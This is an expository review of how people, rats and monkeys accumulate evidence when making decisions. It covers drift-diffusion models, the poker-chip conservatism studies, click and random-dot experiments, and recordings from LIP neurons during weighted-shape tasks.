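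Carrillo, Cordier and colleagues (2013), in *Complexity Reduction of Rate-Equations Models for Two-Choice Decision-Making*, reduced a model of two competing groups of neurons to a single variable, which makes it easier to compare with the drift-diffusion model. The variable moves like a ball on a surface with up to three hollows, one for being undecided and one for each choice, while noise shakes it from side to side. The effect of a piece of evidence therefore depends on where the ball is. In the drift-diffusion model the surface is a straight slope, so a piece of evidence moves the total equally far whatever its current value.

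### Spiking networks that approximate drift-diffusion

Jaffard, Mezzadri and colleagues (2025), in *Spiking Neural Models for Decision-Making Tasks with Learning*, proved that some spiking models approximate a diffusion. They began with one neuron for each possible answer, each firing independently. If a Poisson neuron fires at rate μ, its spike count after t seconds has mean μt and variance μt. A diffusion with drift μ and the same variance can follow the count closely, so the two models make similar choices at similar times.

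Jaffard and colleagues then replaced the independent neurons with a network in which each spike changes the probability of later spikes in connected neurons. The network learns by a local rule, which adjusts each connection without information from the rest of the network. They proved that under certain conditions the network learns to choose correctly, and that its behaviour approximates a diffusion with correlated noise. This helps explain how a brain might acquire suitable connection strengths, which many earlier models left unexplained.

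But these diffusions differ from the one equivalent to the SPRT because each answer has its own total, and the first total to reach a threshold wins, as in the race model. The odds at the finish therefore vary. If two independent Poisson neurons race to 10 spikes, and the one for the correct answer fires twice as fast as the other, a finish of 10 to 3 means odds of 128 to 1 in favour of the winner, but a finish of 10 to 9 means odds of only 2 to 1.

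## Experiments on whether people and animals add evidence

Someone who adds weights of evidence should change their log-odds by the same amount after each independent observation of the same kind. Psychologists can check this by asking people to state probabilities. For animals, and for decisions that take less than a second, they have to infer the changes in log-odds from choices and response times.

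### Poker chips and conservatism

*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes a task that became standard. An experimenter showed five students at the University of Michigan one of ten bags, each holding 100 poker chips. Most of the chips were red in some bags and blue in the others. The students knew how many bags there were of each kind and whether the majority colour made up 60 or 70 per cent of the chips. The experimenter drew 20 chips one at a time, putting each one back, and the students revised their probabilities after every draw. Each student judged 24 such series.

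The draws are independent given the bag, so each chip has a fixed weight. When 70 per cent of the chips in each bag are one colour, a red chip adds 3.7 decibans in favour of "mostly red" and a blue chip subtracts the same. If four more red chips than blue have been drawn, the total is 14.7 decibans, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 97 per cent. The experimenters converted the students' answers to log-odds and subtracted the prior log-odds to find the weights the students used.

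The students revised their estimates in the right direction but by much too little, an error that psychologists call conservatism. When 70 per cent of the chips in a bag were the majority colour, one student gave answers that would have been correct for a bag with only 51 to 55 per cent. When Bayes' theorem gave a probability above 0.999, people typically answered between 0.80 and 0.90.

A simple formula described most of the answers:

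change in stated log-odds = k × correct weight of evidence

In a second experiment, 15 students judged 70 per cent bags in one of three ways. Edwards fitted k separately for each student.

| How the students answered | Range of k | Bag that would justify the group's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing 100 washers between two pegs | 0.15–0.31 | 55 per cent majority |
| Stating the odds aloud | 0.21–0.60 | 56 per cent majority |
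| Setting a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds | 0.17–0.76 | 57 per cent majority |

A person with a constant k still adds evidence, because each chip moves the stated log-odds by a fixed amount, although that amount is too small. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three further experiments that support this description. The degree of conservatism did not depend on the prior probabilities and stayed the same as more chips appeared. But k varied with the kind of evidence. People were less conservative when each chip was less informative, and Edwards had even found that they overreacted to nearly worthless evidence.

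When the bags had a 60 per cent majority, seven of the ten students who gave odds stated the ratio of red to blue chips they had seen, which does not look like adding evidence. After 12 red chips and 8 blue ones, this rule gives odds of 1.5 to 1, while the correct odds are 5 to 1. After 24 red and 16 blue, it still gives 1.5 to 1, but the correct odds are 26 to 1. Edwards left these answers out of the analysis, partly because some students said they were still thinking of the 70 per cent bags from an earlier session.

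### Competing explanations of conservatism

*A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969) reviewed two popular explanations of conservative inference and proposed response bias as a third. The misperception hypothesis is that people use the wrong likelihood ratios but combine them correctly. The misaggregation hypothesis is that they judge each piece of evidence correctly but combine the pieces badly.

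The evidence for misaggregation came from studies ranging from medical diagnosis to simulated military intelligence. People judged the likelihood ratio of each item of evidence and also gave overall odds. When the experimenters multiplied people's ratios, the result was closer to the correct odds than the overall odds people gave. Based on such findings, Edwards proposed that military systems should have people estimate the likelihoods and a machine combine them.

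Supporters of the misperception explanation pointed out that people expect samples to vary more than they do, which would make any sample seem less informative. Edwards objected that most of these studies had asked about whole samples instead of single items. A person has to combine several items to judge a sample, so the error might have arisen in combining them.

Neither hypothesis explains why people often respond almost correctly to the first item in a series and become conservative only later. Du Charme suggested that people misreport their beliefs because they avoid extreme numbers. In his experiments, people saw values from one of two normal distributions and revised their odds after each. They revised them correctly within one log unit of even odds and too little outside that range. When Du Charme started them from other prior odds, the range of correct revision shifted to centre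 on those odds. Avoiding extreme numbers would not produce this shift, so people may instead have resisted moving far from where they began.

If Du Charme is right, people might add evidence correctly and only their answers would be conservative. But his account fits poorly with the Michigan students, whose k was well below 1 throughout and did not fall as the chips accumulated. The effect of payoffs does suggest that answers partly reflect how people choose to report. For example, a payoff proportional to the probability that a person gave to the correct hypothesis rewards exaggeration. If someone believes that "red" has a probability of 0.7 and reports r, their expected payoff is proportional to 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest when r is 1. Of the payoffs that Phillips and Edwards tried, this one brought the answers closest to Bayes' theorem overall, but it also made people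 overestimate considerably.

Conservatism might also be a reasonable response to doubt. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* argues that people have good reason to discount what others tell them, because other people's interests differ from their own, while their own senses have evolved to be reliable. But the doubt would have to be extreme to explain the poker-chip results. A student who treated a 70 per cent bag like a 55 per cent bag would have to think that the experimenter reported the wrong colour on 37.5 per cent of draws.

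People may also discount evidence out of habit, because in everyday life it often repeats itself. If every pair of normally distributed readings has a correlation of 0.2, the correct total falls from 56 per cent of the simple sum after five readings to 21 per cent after twenty. Phillips and Edwards found no such trend. Dependence only between neighbouring draws would produce a steadier discount, so it is harder to rule out.

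Winkler and Murphy (1973), in *Experiments in the Laboratory and the Real World*, questioned whether these results apply outside the laboratory, and noted that many researchers had come to think that conservatism depends heavily on the situation. Conservatism recurs in later experiments of the same general kind. *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait* reports that people revised their probabilities less than Bayes' theorem requires for all but the most extreme priors. Their revisions also differed too little in size between priors near 50 per cent and priors near 0 or 100.

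### Distorted log-odds

In 2012, Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney brought together results from many tasks in which people judge or use probabilities. They found that the errors often follow a straight line on the log-odds scale:

reported log-odds = γ × true log-odds + β

If γ is 0.6 and β is 0, a person reports a true probability of 1 per cent as 6 and a true probability of 90 per cent as 79. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people watched displays whose proportions kept changing and reported the proportion in the last one. Most overstated small proportions and understated large ones, as they would with γ below 1, but a few did the opposite. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* proposes that people represent probabilities on an internal log-odds scale with a limited range.

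This distortion can look exactly like conservatism. If someone adds correctly but reports γ times the total, every observation will seem to have γ times its proper weight, so γ plays the role of k. But the distortion should also shrink the prior, whereas someone who only underestimates new evidence should give the prior its full weight.

*Gambling habits and Probability Judgements in a Bayesian Task Environment* reports a regression that predicts people's stated log-odds from the log-odds of the prior and the weight of the new evidence. Both coefficients would be 1 if people added evidence correctly, but the estimates were 0.32 for the prior and 0.30 for the evidence. With prior odds of 4 to 1 and a likelihood ratio of 4, these people would give a probability of about 71 per cent instead of 94. The two coefficients are close enough to suggest that people distorted only the total, though they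 might also have discounted the prior and the evidence separately by similar amounts.

People's errors are so regular on the log-odds scale that there is some reason to think they use something like it. This does not show that they add on that scale, because in many of these tasks they judged only a single probability or proportion.

### Early motion counts for more

Asking subjects to choose between two directions of motion avoids the problem of having them report a number. If a monkey adds all the evidence it sees, watching four times as long should halve the coherence it needs to reach a given accuracy, because the average total grows in proportion to time while its spread grows only with the square root of time.

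In *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008) tested two monkeys on random-dot displays lasting between 80 and 1,500 milliseconds. After about 420 milliseconds, longer viewing helped less than perfect addition predicts. Researchers had usually attributed such a shortfall to a leak. Kiani and colleagues proposed instead that the monkeys stopped adding once the total reached a bound, even though the dots were still moving and the animals could not yet answer.

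Late evidence should count for more than early evidence if there is a leak, and for less if there is a bound. In a further 18,017 trials with one monkey, the experimenters raised or lowered the coherence by 3.2 percentage points for 200 milliseconds. This pulse was too weak to stand out from the normal flicker. In long trials, the earliest quarter of the pulses shifted the monkey's choices about as much as an extra 1.1 percentage points of coherence throughout the trial would have. The estimated effect fell to about zero for the latest quarter, although the rate of decline was uncertain.

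Both models could reproduce how accuracy changed with viewing time, but the fit favoured the model with the bound by a Bayes factor of about 8 × 10¹², or 129 decibans. This is very strong evidence, but it compares only these two models. A network like Wang's, in which an early lead strengthens itself, also gives early evidence more influence.

### Rats and people counting clicks

Random dots make addition harder to measure because the experimenter has to estimate how much evidence each moment contained. Brunton, Botvinick and Brody (2013), in *Rats and Humans Can Optimally Accumulate Evidence for Decision-Making*, used separate, countable pieces of evidence instead. Nineteen rats and three people heard randomly timed clicks from the left and the right, then had to choose the side with more clicks. Four people did a similar task with tilted flashes. The sounds lasted up to one second for the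 rats, and the human tasks lasted up to four seconds.

Brunton and colleagues fitted a model that kept a running difference between right and left clicks. The model allowed this difference to leak away or to feed its own growth, and it included a bound and two kinds of noise. Noise in memory increases with the length of the trial, while noise in the input increases with the number of clicks. Because the number of clicks varied even among trials of equal length, the researchers could use the choices to separate the two kinds of noise.

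The best estimate of the memory noise was zero for 13 of the 19 rats and for all the people. Nearly all the errors came from noise that entered with each click. Its variance was 1.90 squared clicks per click in rats, 0.50 in people who heard clicks and 0.24 in people who saw flashes. Suppose there are 12 clicks on one side and 8 on the other. The difference is 4, and the rats' noise has a standard deviation of √(20 × 1.90), or 6.2. A typical rat would therefore choose correctly about 74 per cent of the time, and a person hearing the same clicks about 90 per cent of the time. Mistaking the side of one click in five would have about the same effect as the rats' noise.

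For most subjects, the best-fitting bound was so high that it had no effect. The rats also responded less to a click that came soon after another. The second click's effect was 17 per cent of normal immediately after the first, but recovered within a fraction of a second. Because the clicks were randomly timed, the rats lost evidence by responding this way. The reduction would make sense if clicks close together repeated the same information.

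The leak was small only in relation to the length of the trials. The average rate at which the total decayed or amplified itself was 0.91 per second in rats and 0.23 per second in people. With a leak of 0.91 per second, a click at the start of a one-second sound would keep 40 per cent of its influence by the end. At the human rate, its influence would take four seconds to fall that far. The averages ignore the direction of the change and include estimation errors, so they probably exaggerate the departure from a perfect sum. For the rat that Brunton and colleagues show in detail, the rate was indistinguishable from zero, and clicks at all times had a similar influence.

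Two tests relied less on the fitted model. Among trials matched for the number of clicks on each side, noise in memory should make longer trials harder. The example rat did better on longer trials, as expected if its memory was noiseless and widely spaced clicks interfered less with each other. After Brunton and colleagues fitted the model to trials with more clicks, it also predicted each subject's accuracy on short trials with only a few.

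As with spikes, the odds depend on the average rates as well as on the lead in clicks. Each click of the lead is worth 1.1 nats if the leading side clicks three times as often as the other on average, but only 0.4 if it clicks one and a half times as often. The rats could choose correctly without knowing either figure. Yang and Shadlen (2007) trained two monkeys to choose between targets after seeing four shapes, and the monkeys had to learn how much different shapes were worth as evidence.

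### Response speed and the number of dots

Evidence can also add across space. In *The random dot tachistogram*, Genest, Hammond and Carpenter (2016) showed five people, two of them authors, a field of 100 stationary dots that all jumped once, some to the left and the rest to the right. The participants moved their eyes in the direction most of the dots had jumped. The jump was instantaneous, so there was no stream of evidence, but response times still varied as usual. They varied just as much for the three people tested with the same dots and movements on every trial, so the variation came from inside the brain.

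Genest and colleagues explained the times with a race between two signals, one for each direction. Each signal rises in a straight line to a threshold, at a rate that varies randomly from trial to trial. The average rate increased in proportion to the percentage of dots that moved in the signal's direction, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 for the five people.

This is what one would expect if each dot provided an equal weight of evidence. Suppose that each dot moves right with probability p if the answer is "right" and with probability 1 − p if it is "left", independently of the others. If R dots move right and L move left, the log-odds from an even prior are

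(R − L) × ln[p/(1 − p)]

Since R and L always add up to 100, the log-odds are a linear function of R, but the number of dots is too, so the experiment cannot distinguish a brain that adds weights of evidence from one that counts dots. The experiment also presents the evidence all at once, and people may use a different process to add evidence over time.

Some behaviour depends on how reliable the evidence is. Cassey, Evens and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Sampling of Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, asked eight people which of two dot patterns was moving in a more clockwise direction. Each pattern moved only while the person looked at it, and they had 1.5 seconds to divide between the two. The best strategy is to divide the time in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise in each pattern. The participants spent longer on the noisier pattern but departed from the ideal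 in other ways. Telling them beforehand how noisy the patterns were did not measurably improve their accuracy.

### Do people discount evidence that repeats itself?

In the poker-chip and click experiments, simple addition was correct because the observations were conditionally independent. Outside the laboratory, two informants may have talked to each other or used the same data. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (2025), Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch tested whether people allow for such dependence. They analysed the answers of 465 people who imagined investigating a warehouse fire that was equally likely to be an accident or arson.

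An expert, Eric, first reported arson after examining an oily rag. Participants then considered two more experts: Robert, who had read Eric's report, and Jimmy, who had not. The experiment varied across groups of participants whether Robert and Jimmy worked for the same company as Eric, examined the same evidence as he did, and agreed with him.

Most people said they would rather see the report from Jimmy, the independent expert. This preference was stronger when the new experts shared Eric's company and evidence. It disappeared when both the company and the evidence were different, and more people thought the two reports were equally valuable. So people recognised dependence and generally saw it as a disadvantage.

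Madsen and colleagues conclude that people did not make the corresponding adjustment, and revised the probability of arson by similar amounts after Robert's report and after Jimmy's. Using the same evidence as Eric or working for the same company also made no difference. As in the example of Bailey and Campbell, Robert's agreement should usually count for less than Jimmy's, and his disagreement may count for more. Someone who treats all four cases alike will count shared information twice when the reports agree.

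The scenario did not give the experts' error rates, so there was no single correct answer. The same participants judged both experts, and for each one they had to imagine that they had not read the other's report. The statistical analysis also lists a strong effect of the second source, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that people treated the two alike. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence that people fail to apply an insight about dependence to their probability estimates than as a measure of how large that failure is.

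### Choosing without adding

The most serious objection to the perceptual experiments is that the subjects might not add evidence at all. An animal could judge the motion from a brief snapshot at a random moment and ignore the rest. Or it could wait for a single sample strong enough to decide on, a strategy called extrema detection. By some measures, such strategies can perform almost as well as the best possible one.

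Accuracy at a single viewing time cannot distinguish someone who adds up evidence from someone who relies on a single sample, or snapshot. If each sample has a mean of m and a standard deviation of 1, one sample gives the right answer with probability Φ(m). Someone who adds 25 samples with the same mean but a standard deviation of 5 is right just as often. Experimenters cannot observe the noise inside the brain, so they usually choose whatever noise level best fits the data.

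If the animals relied on a single snapshot of the evidence, longer viewing would not improve their accuracy, but it did for both the monkeys and the rats. Extrema detection is harder to reject because it predicts this improvement. It also gives early evidence more influence, since later samples matter only if no earlier one has settled the choice. The weaker effect of later motion pulses in the experiment by Kiani and colleagues is therefore not proof that the monkeys added evidence.

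Response times may not settle the matter either. Suppose one observer answers as soon as a single sample exceeds 2 or falls below −2. A second observer adds up samples with 2.2 times as much noise and answers when the sum reaches 11.3 or −11.3. The first observer takes five samples' worth of time longer than the second to see the stimulus and move. The table uses the drift-diffusion formulas for the second observer. Its times are in samples and include the first observer's extra five.

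| Mean of each sample | Correct, one strong sample | Correct, running sum | Mean time, one strong sample | Mean time, running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 27.0 | 26.8 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 62% | 26.5 | 26.3 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 91% | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 11.2 | 11.1 |

A researcher who looked only at accuracy and mean response times could fit a drift-diffusion model to the first observer and wrongly conclude that this observer adds evidence. The two observers differ in the noise of a single sample and in the time they need to see and move, so measuring either quantity independently would help to tell them apart. The full distribution of response times would also help, because the first observer is more likely to decide on the first sample than on any later one, while the second almost never decides so soon. But variation in the time needed to see and move can make this difference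 harder to detect.

Other models lie between a snapshot and a full sum. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* discusses the urgency-gating model of Paul Cisek and colleagues, which smooths the evidence over a short period and multiplies it by the elapsed time. The smoothing is a sum with a rapid leak, so the model differs from other leaky models mainly in how long evidence lasts. Cisek and colleagues found that their model explained choices about changing evidence better than bounded sums did. Forgetting is useful when evidence changes, so we can infer little from this result about what happens when the truth is fixed.

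The click experiment provides stronger evidence for a long-lasting sum than the random-dot choices do. The model that Brunton and colleagues fitted could also describe a rat that decides as soon as it hears three clicks from one side within 50 milliseconds, but the best-fitting values were those of a gradual sum. When fitted to longer trials, the model also accurately predicted how individual rats did on very short ones, which constrains the estimate of the noise in each click. If the rats had based each choice on a snapshot of the clicks, the model would have overestimated that noise, and the rats would have done better on the shortest trials than it predicted. If they had guessed whenever no burst of clicks was convincing, they would probably have done worse than predicted. Neither strategy readily explains the accurate predictions, although the model did not include every possible way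 of choosing without adding.

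## Firing rates averaged over many decisions

Choices and response times reveal only where a running total ended up. Researchers can use an electrode beside a neuron to record its activity while the monkey is still deciding, when the total should be growing. But a neuron that fires 40 times per second produces only about four spikes in a tenth of a second, and the number varies from trial to trial. Researchers therefore average the neuron's firing rate over many trials of the same kind.

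### Rising rates and a common level

Shadlen and Newsome (2001), in *Neural Basis of a Perceptual Decision in the Parietal Cortex (Area LIP)*, recorded from 104 LIP neurons while two monkeys judged random dots. They chose neurons that kept firing while a monkey waited to look at a target. During the task, one target lay in the neuron's response field and the other well outside it. The dots moved for up to two seconds, and the monkey then had to wait before answering.

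Every neuron fired more when the monkey judged that the dots were moving towards the target in the response field. For most neurons, the difference appeared while the dots were still moving, and the average rates began to rise or fall clearly about 175 milliseconds after the dots appeared. The rates for the two judgements differed even at 0 per cent coherence, so the activity depended on the monkey's judgement and not just on the dots. Motion strength had a smaller effect. In the second half-second of viewing, going from the weakest to the strongest motion raised the average rate by 2.7 spikes per second for motion towards the response field and lowered it by 4.2 for motion away from it.

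Because these monkeys had to wait, nobody could tell when they had decided. Shadlen's laboratory therefore recorded 54 LIP neurons during the response-time version of the task and published the results in 2002. When the monkey chose the target in the response field, the average firing rate rose by about 22 spikes per second each second at 0 per cent coherence, and by about 89 at 51.2 per cent. About 50 milliseconds before the eye movement, the rate had reached about 69 spikes per second at every coherence. When the monkey chose the other target, the rate fell further for stronger motion and did not reach a common level before the eye movement.

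This pattern fits a race between two totals, because the losing total can be at any level when the race ends. The errors also fit a race. When the monkey wrongly chose the target in the response field, the firing rate rose more slowly than on correct trials, as expected if the dots were providing evidence against that choice.

### The unknown scale

The rising rates do not reveal what units the neurons use. Let x be a sum of raw evidence, such as the difference in spikes between two opposed groups of MT neurons, and suppose that an LIP neuron fires at the rate

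r = r₀ + gx

where r₀ is the starting rate and g is the number of spikes per second for each unit of x. If all the evidence in a decision is equally reliable, the log-odds are kx for some constant k, so

r = r₀ + (g/k) × log-odds

The rate is then a linear function of both the raw sum and the log-odds. Nobody knows g in advance, so the slope is not evidence for one over the other.

Motion coherence is constant within a random-dot trial, so k is constant too. Between trials k varies, and the firing rate reached before a choice counts against a simple log-odds code. The rate was the same before choices at 51.2 per cent coherence, which were almost always right, as before choices at 0 per cent, which were no better than guesses. The monkey did not know the coherence, but even an observer who allows for that has lower log-odds when x has risen slowly. The final rate did not depend on how long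 the monkey took, so it cannot represent a fixed log-odds unless a growing urgency signal made up the difference.

The conversion from evidence to spikes may also depend on the task. The 2002 experiment tested 38 of the neurons in both the response-time version and a version with a fixed viewing time. When the monkey chose the target in the response field, rates during the motion were about 14 spikes per second higher in the response-time version. Only about 4 of those 14 spikes per second were present before the dots moved.

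A better test is to show the monkey several pieces of evidence within one decision, each with a different known reliability. Arbitrary symbols are useful as evidence here. Stronger motion drives MT neurons harder, so a neuron that merely added up their activity would respond more to it. A triangle is not a stronger stimulus than a square, so if triangles consistently change a neuron's firing rate more, the difference probably comes from what the monkey has learned about the shapes.

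### Four shapes with assigned weights

Yang and Shadlen, in *Probabilistic reasoning by neurons*, assigned weights to ten shapes. Eight of them had weights of ±0.3, ±0.5, ±0.7 and ±0.9 ban, where a positive weight favoured a red target and a negative weight a green one. The other two had infinite weights, one for each colour. On each trial, a computer drew four shapes at random, allowing repeats, and added them to the screen at half-second intervals. The sum of their weights set the odds that red would be the target with the reward:

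log₁₀(odds on red) = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄

For example, suppose four shapes have weights of 0.9, 0.3, −0.5 and −0.3, which add up to 0.4 ban. The odds that the reward was at the red target are then 2.5 to 1, a probability of 0.72.

The shapes can form 715 combinations, which makes it hard to memorise the answer to each. Each monkey practised the four-shape task for about 130,000 trials. By the time recording began, one chose the better target more than 85 per cent of the time and the other about 75 per cent.

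Yang and Shadlen recorded from 64 LIP neurons and measured their firing rates between 300 and 600 milliseconds after each shape appeared. The average rate was close to a linear function of the total weight of evidence for the target in the response field. The slope was 1.4 spikes per second per ban after the first shape, and 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6 after the second, third and fourth. A ban multiplies the odds by ten, but at 2.5 spikes per second it adds less than one spike to a neuron's count over 300 milliseconds.

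The red and green targets changed places at random, so the same shape favoured the target in the response field on some trials and counted against it on others. The firing rates changed accordingly, so the neurons were not simply responding to particular shapes.

Neither monkey learned the weights perfectly, and the firing rates also reflected their mistakes. The weights implied by each monkey's choices helped to predict the neurons' activity even after the correct weights were taken into account. Random variation in firing was also related to the choices. One extra spike per second from a single neuron went with a shift of about 0.1 ban in the monkey's choices. If the monkey had relied on that neuron alone, the shift would have been 0.4 ban, at 2.5 spikes per second per ban.

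### Why an assigned weight is not a weight of evidence

The assigned weights generally differ from the weights of evidence until the last shape has appeared. To see why, suppose each trial has only two shapes, each equally likely to have a weight of +0.9 or −0.9. If both are positive, the sum is 1.8 bans and red has the reward with probability 0.984. If they have opposite signs, the probability is 0.5. After one positive shape, the probability is the average of these two values, 0.742, which corresponds to only 0.46 ban. A second positive shape then adds 1.34 bans.

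The weights change because the computer drew the shapes first and used their sum to determine the reward. The draws were independent, but they become dependent once we know which target has the reward, as in the earlier two-coin example. When green has the reward in the simplified task, both shapes are positive on only 0.8 per cent of trials, compared with the 6.6 per cent we would see if the shapes were still independent then. Adding a fixed weight of 0.46 for each positive shape would give 0.92 ban, about half the correct total.

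For the real task, Yang and Shadlen calculated how far each shape shifts the log-likelihood ratio on average, in bans, depending on when it appears:

| Assigned weight | First shape | Second shape | Third shape | Fourth shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.9 |

They used the correct log-likelihood ratios in their main analysis, but they also considered a simpler quantity they called the "naive" weight of evidence. A shape's naive weight is its first-position value, wherever the shape appears, as if the shapes were conditionally independent. A monkey could learn the naive weights from how often each shape appears when red is rewarded and when green is rewarded.

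The two accounts differ most for the last shape. A neuron that followed the correct ratio would respond nearly three times as strongly to a 0.9 shape in fourth place as in first, while a neuron that added naive weights would respond equally to both. The measured responses to individual shapes in second, third and fourth place were 2.6, 2.7 and 2.5 spikes per second per ban of correct weight. Taken alone, these nearly constant values favour the correct ratio.

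But by the fourth shape the monkey is close to a choice, which also affects the firing rate. When Yang and Shadlen subtracted the average rate for each choice, the effect of the running total fell from 1.4 spikes per second per ban after the first shape to 0.6 after the fourth. Naive weights would produce a similar decline, to roughly a third of the starting value. But the evidence largely determines the choice, so the subtraction also removes some of the real effect of the evidence, and the decline does not establish the naive account either. Yang and Shadlen did not rule out that account, and pointed out that it predicts the neurons' responses to the two shapes with infinite weights.

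Soltani and Wang proposed a way for the brain to learn the naive values. In their simulations, rewards strengthen or weaken the synapses that carry signals about the shapes, and the synapses come to estimate the naive posterior probability.

The blog post *probabilistic reasoning by neurons* (2013) raises another possibility, that LIP neurons represent the posterior probability itself rather than its log-odds. The two are nearly impossible to tell apart early in a trial, because a first shape with a finite weight leaves the probability of red between 0.32 and 0.68, where probability is almost linear in log-odds. At larger totals the relation curves, because probability levels off near 0 and 1. A straight line also described the average rates after the later shapes, when the totals were more spread out. This somewhat supports log-odds, although the approaching choice also affects those rates.

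Another limitation of the experiment was that all four shapes were on the screen together for half a second before disappearing, so a monkey could have ignored the sequence and judged them together at the end.

### A sequence that the monkey could stop

Kira, Yang and Shadlen (2015), in *A Neural Implementation of Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, changed the task so that the monkey had to remember the evidence and decide when to stop. Each shape disappeared after 250 milliseconds, and new ones kept coming until the monkey moved its eyes to a target. The computer first chose which target would have the reward, then drew shapes independently from one of two distributions, depending on that choice. This satisfies the condition for fixed weights, so a shape with a weight of 0.9 provides 0.9 ban of evidence wherever it appears. The eight shapes had weights between −0.9 and 0.9.

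A monkey that knew the weights perfectly but used only one shape could be right 63 per cent of the time. Both monkeys did much better:

| | Monkey E | Monkey J |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 85% | 80% |
| Choices that agreed with the total evidence | 90% | 97% |
| Average number of shapes used | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Reward rate, as a share of the maximum | 86% | 92% |

These counts leave out shapes that came too late to affect the choice, within about the last quarter of a second for monkey E and somewhat less for monkey J. All the earlier shapes affected the choices. The average total evidence at the end was similar whether the monkey had used few shapes or many, as expected if the decision ended when the evidence reached a bound. If the monkeys had stopped for a reason unrelated to the evidence, the total would have grown in proportion to the number of shapes.

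Kira and colleagues recorded from 67 LIP neurons. Shapes that favoured the target in the response field raised the average rate, and shapes that favoured the other target lowered it, though only slightly in monkey E. Shapes with larger weights generally had larger effects. The relation between the rate and the running total stayed roughly the same over the first five or six shapes, so the neurons' activity still reflected shapes that had disappeared. Before the monkey chose the target in the response field, the rate approached about 50 spikes per second, whether the choice was right or wrong.

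The shape recordings are stronger evidence for a log-odds scale than the random-dot recordings, because shapes of different reliability changed the same neurons' rates by different amounts within a single decision. However, they support only the relative sizes of the weights. A monkey that halved every weight and its bound would make the same choices at the same times. The prior odds were even in both shape experiments, so the monkeys never had to combine the shapes with information that required the right absolute scale.

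### Departures from the SPRT

In a pure SPRT, the final totals would all lie at or just beyond the bounds. The monkeys' final totals varied widely around their average, and monkey E chose against the total evidence on one trial in ten.

To explain this, Kira and colleagues simulated a race between two populations of neurons, in which each shape changed the firing rates by a noisy amount. They took the starting rates, the bound, the average effect of each shape and the average delays from the recordings. They fitted only the size of the noise and the variability of the delay before the eye movement. The model approximated the distributions of response times. It also predicted how choices depended on the evidence and how much the final totals varied.

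In this model, the bound applies to a noisy firing rate, not to the true weight of evidence. The noise can explain why monkey J tended to have a larger total when it used more shapes. If three shapes provide enough evidence but noise keeps the rate just below the bound, the monkey waits for a fourth shape, which will probably add evidence on the same side.

Shapes shown shortly before the decision also influenced the choice more than early ones did. The model reproduces this difference without forgetting any evidence, so the difference need not come from a leak. A trial is more likely to last long if its early shapes happened to move the firing rate less than usual, so early shapes appear weak on long trials.

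The monkeys also gave some shapes the wrong relative weights, but in a simulation without noise these mistakes lowered the reward rate by only about 1 per cent. Kira and colleagues considered noise the more important cause of lost rewards. Monkey E's neurons showed an urgency signal.

The recordings from monkey J leave a larger gap, because neurons followed the evidence when the red target was in their response field but not when the green target was there, although the monkey performed equally well. Kira and colleagues suggest that this monkey may have decided for or against red, or that another brain area handled the evidence for green. The first explanation would require a lower bound for rejecting red. But when the monkey chose green, the firing rates of neurons for the red target continued to reflect the strength of the evidence until the eye movement and did not converge on a common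 value.

Neither experiment explains how the brain turns a shape into a weight. Subtracting the activity of opposed neurons works for moving dots, but a shape such as a pentagon has no natural opposite, so the brain must have learned each shape's weight in some other way.

### Eye movements and rewards

LIP neurons may follow the evidence only because the evidence leads the monkey to plan an eye movement. Shadlen and Newsome tested one version of this explanation, that stronger motion slightly changed the eye movements, which in turn changed the firing. They had records of the movements' delay, size, direction, accuracy, speed and duration for 45 neurons. After they allowed for all six, strong motion towards the response field still raised the firing rate by an average of 3.9 spikes per second compared with no net motion.

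Yang and Shadlen checked whether the final choice could explain the effect of the shapes on firing rates. When they removed differences between the two choices, the effect remained in the average rates after every shape. Among individual neurons that had shown a significant effect, 84 per cent still showed it after the first shape, but only 28 per cent did after the fourth. So a settled plan could explain much of the later activity, but it is hard to explain the early activity that way.

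A movement plan may also be tentative and grow stronger as evidence accumulates, so average rates cannot tell us whether LIP neurons add the evidence themselves or receive a total from elsewhere and use it to prepare a movement. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* (Huk and Meister, 2012) stresses that such correlations leave open how LIP neurons carry out their computations. Averages can also hide sudden jumps in firing rate on individual trials.

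Expected reward is another rival explanation. In both shape experiments, evidence for a target also raised the expected reward for choosing it. Yang and Shadlen accept that LIP may represent value as well as evidence.

Rorie, Gao and colleagues (2010), in *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making*, varied sensory evidence and reward separately. Their monkeys judged the motion of random dots, and the colour of each target showed whether choosing it correctly would earn one or two units of juice. Most of the 82 LIP neurons reflected the strength of the motion, the value of the target in the response field and the value of the other target. The rewards affected where the accumulation started but had little or no effect on its speed.

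A decision-maker seeking reward needs to shift its starting point. If a correct "up" earns twice as much as a correct "down", the monkey should choose "up" whenever the odds on it are better than 1 to 2. It can do this by adding 3 decibans to the log-odds for "up" and choosing "up" if the result is positive. The monkeys' bias was nearly optimal. The activity therefore appears to represent a decision variable that includes rewards, and it would be proportional to the log-odds only when the two rewards are equal.

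### Are LIP neurons accumulators?

In *Accumulators, Neurons, and Response Time*, Schall (2019) agrees that accumulator models describe behaviour well but doubts that we can identify their parts with particular neurons. To be accumulators, the neurons would need suitable inputs and outputs, and their activity would have to match the model's in timing, duration and size.

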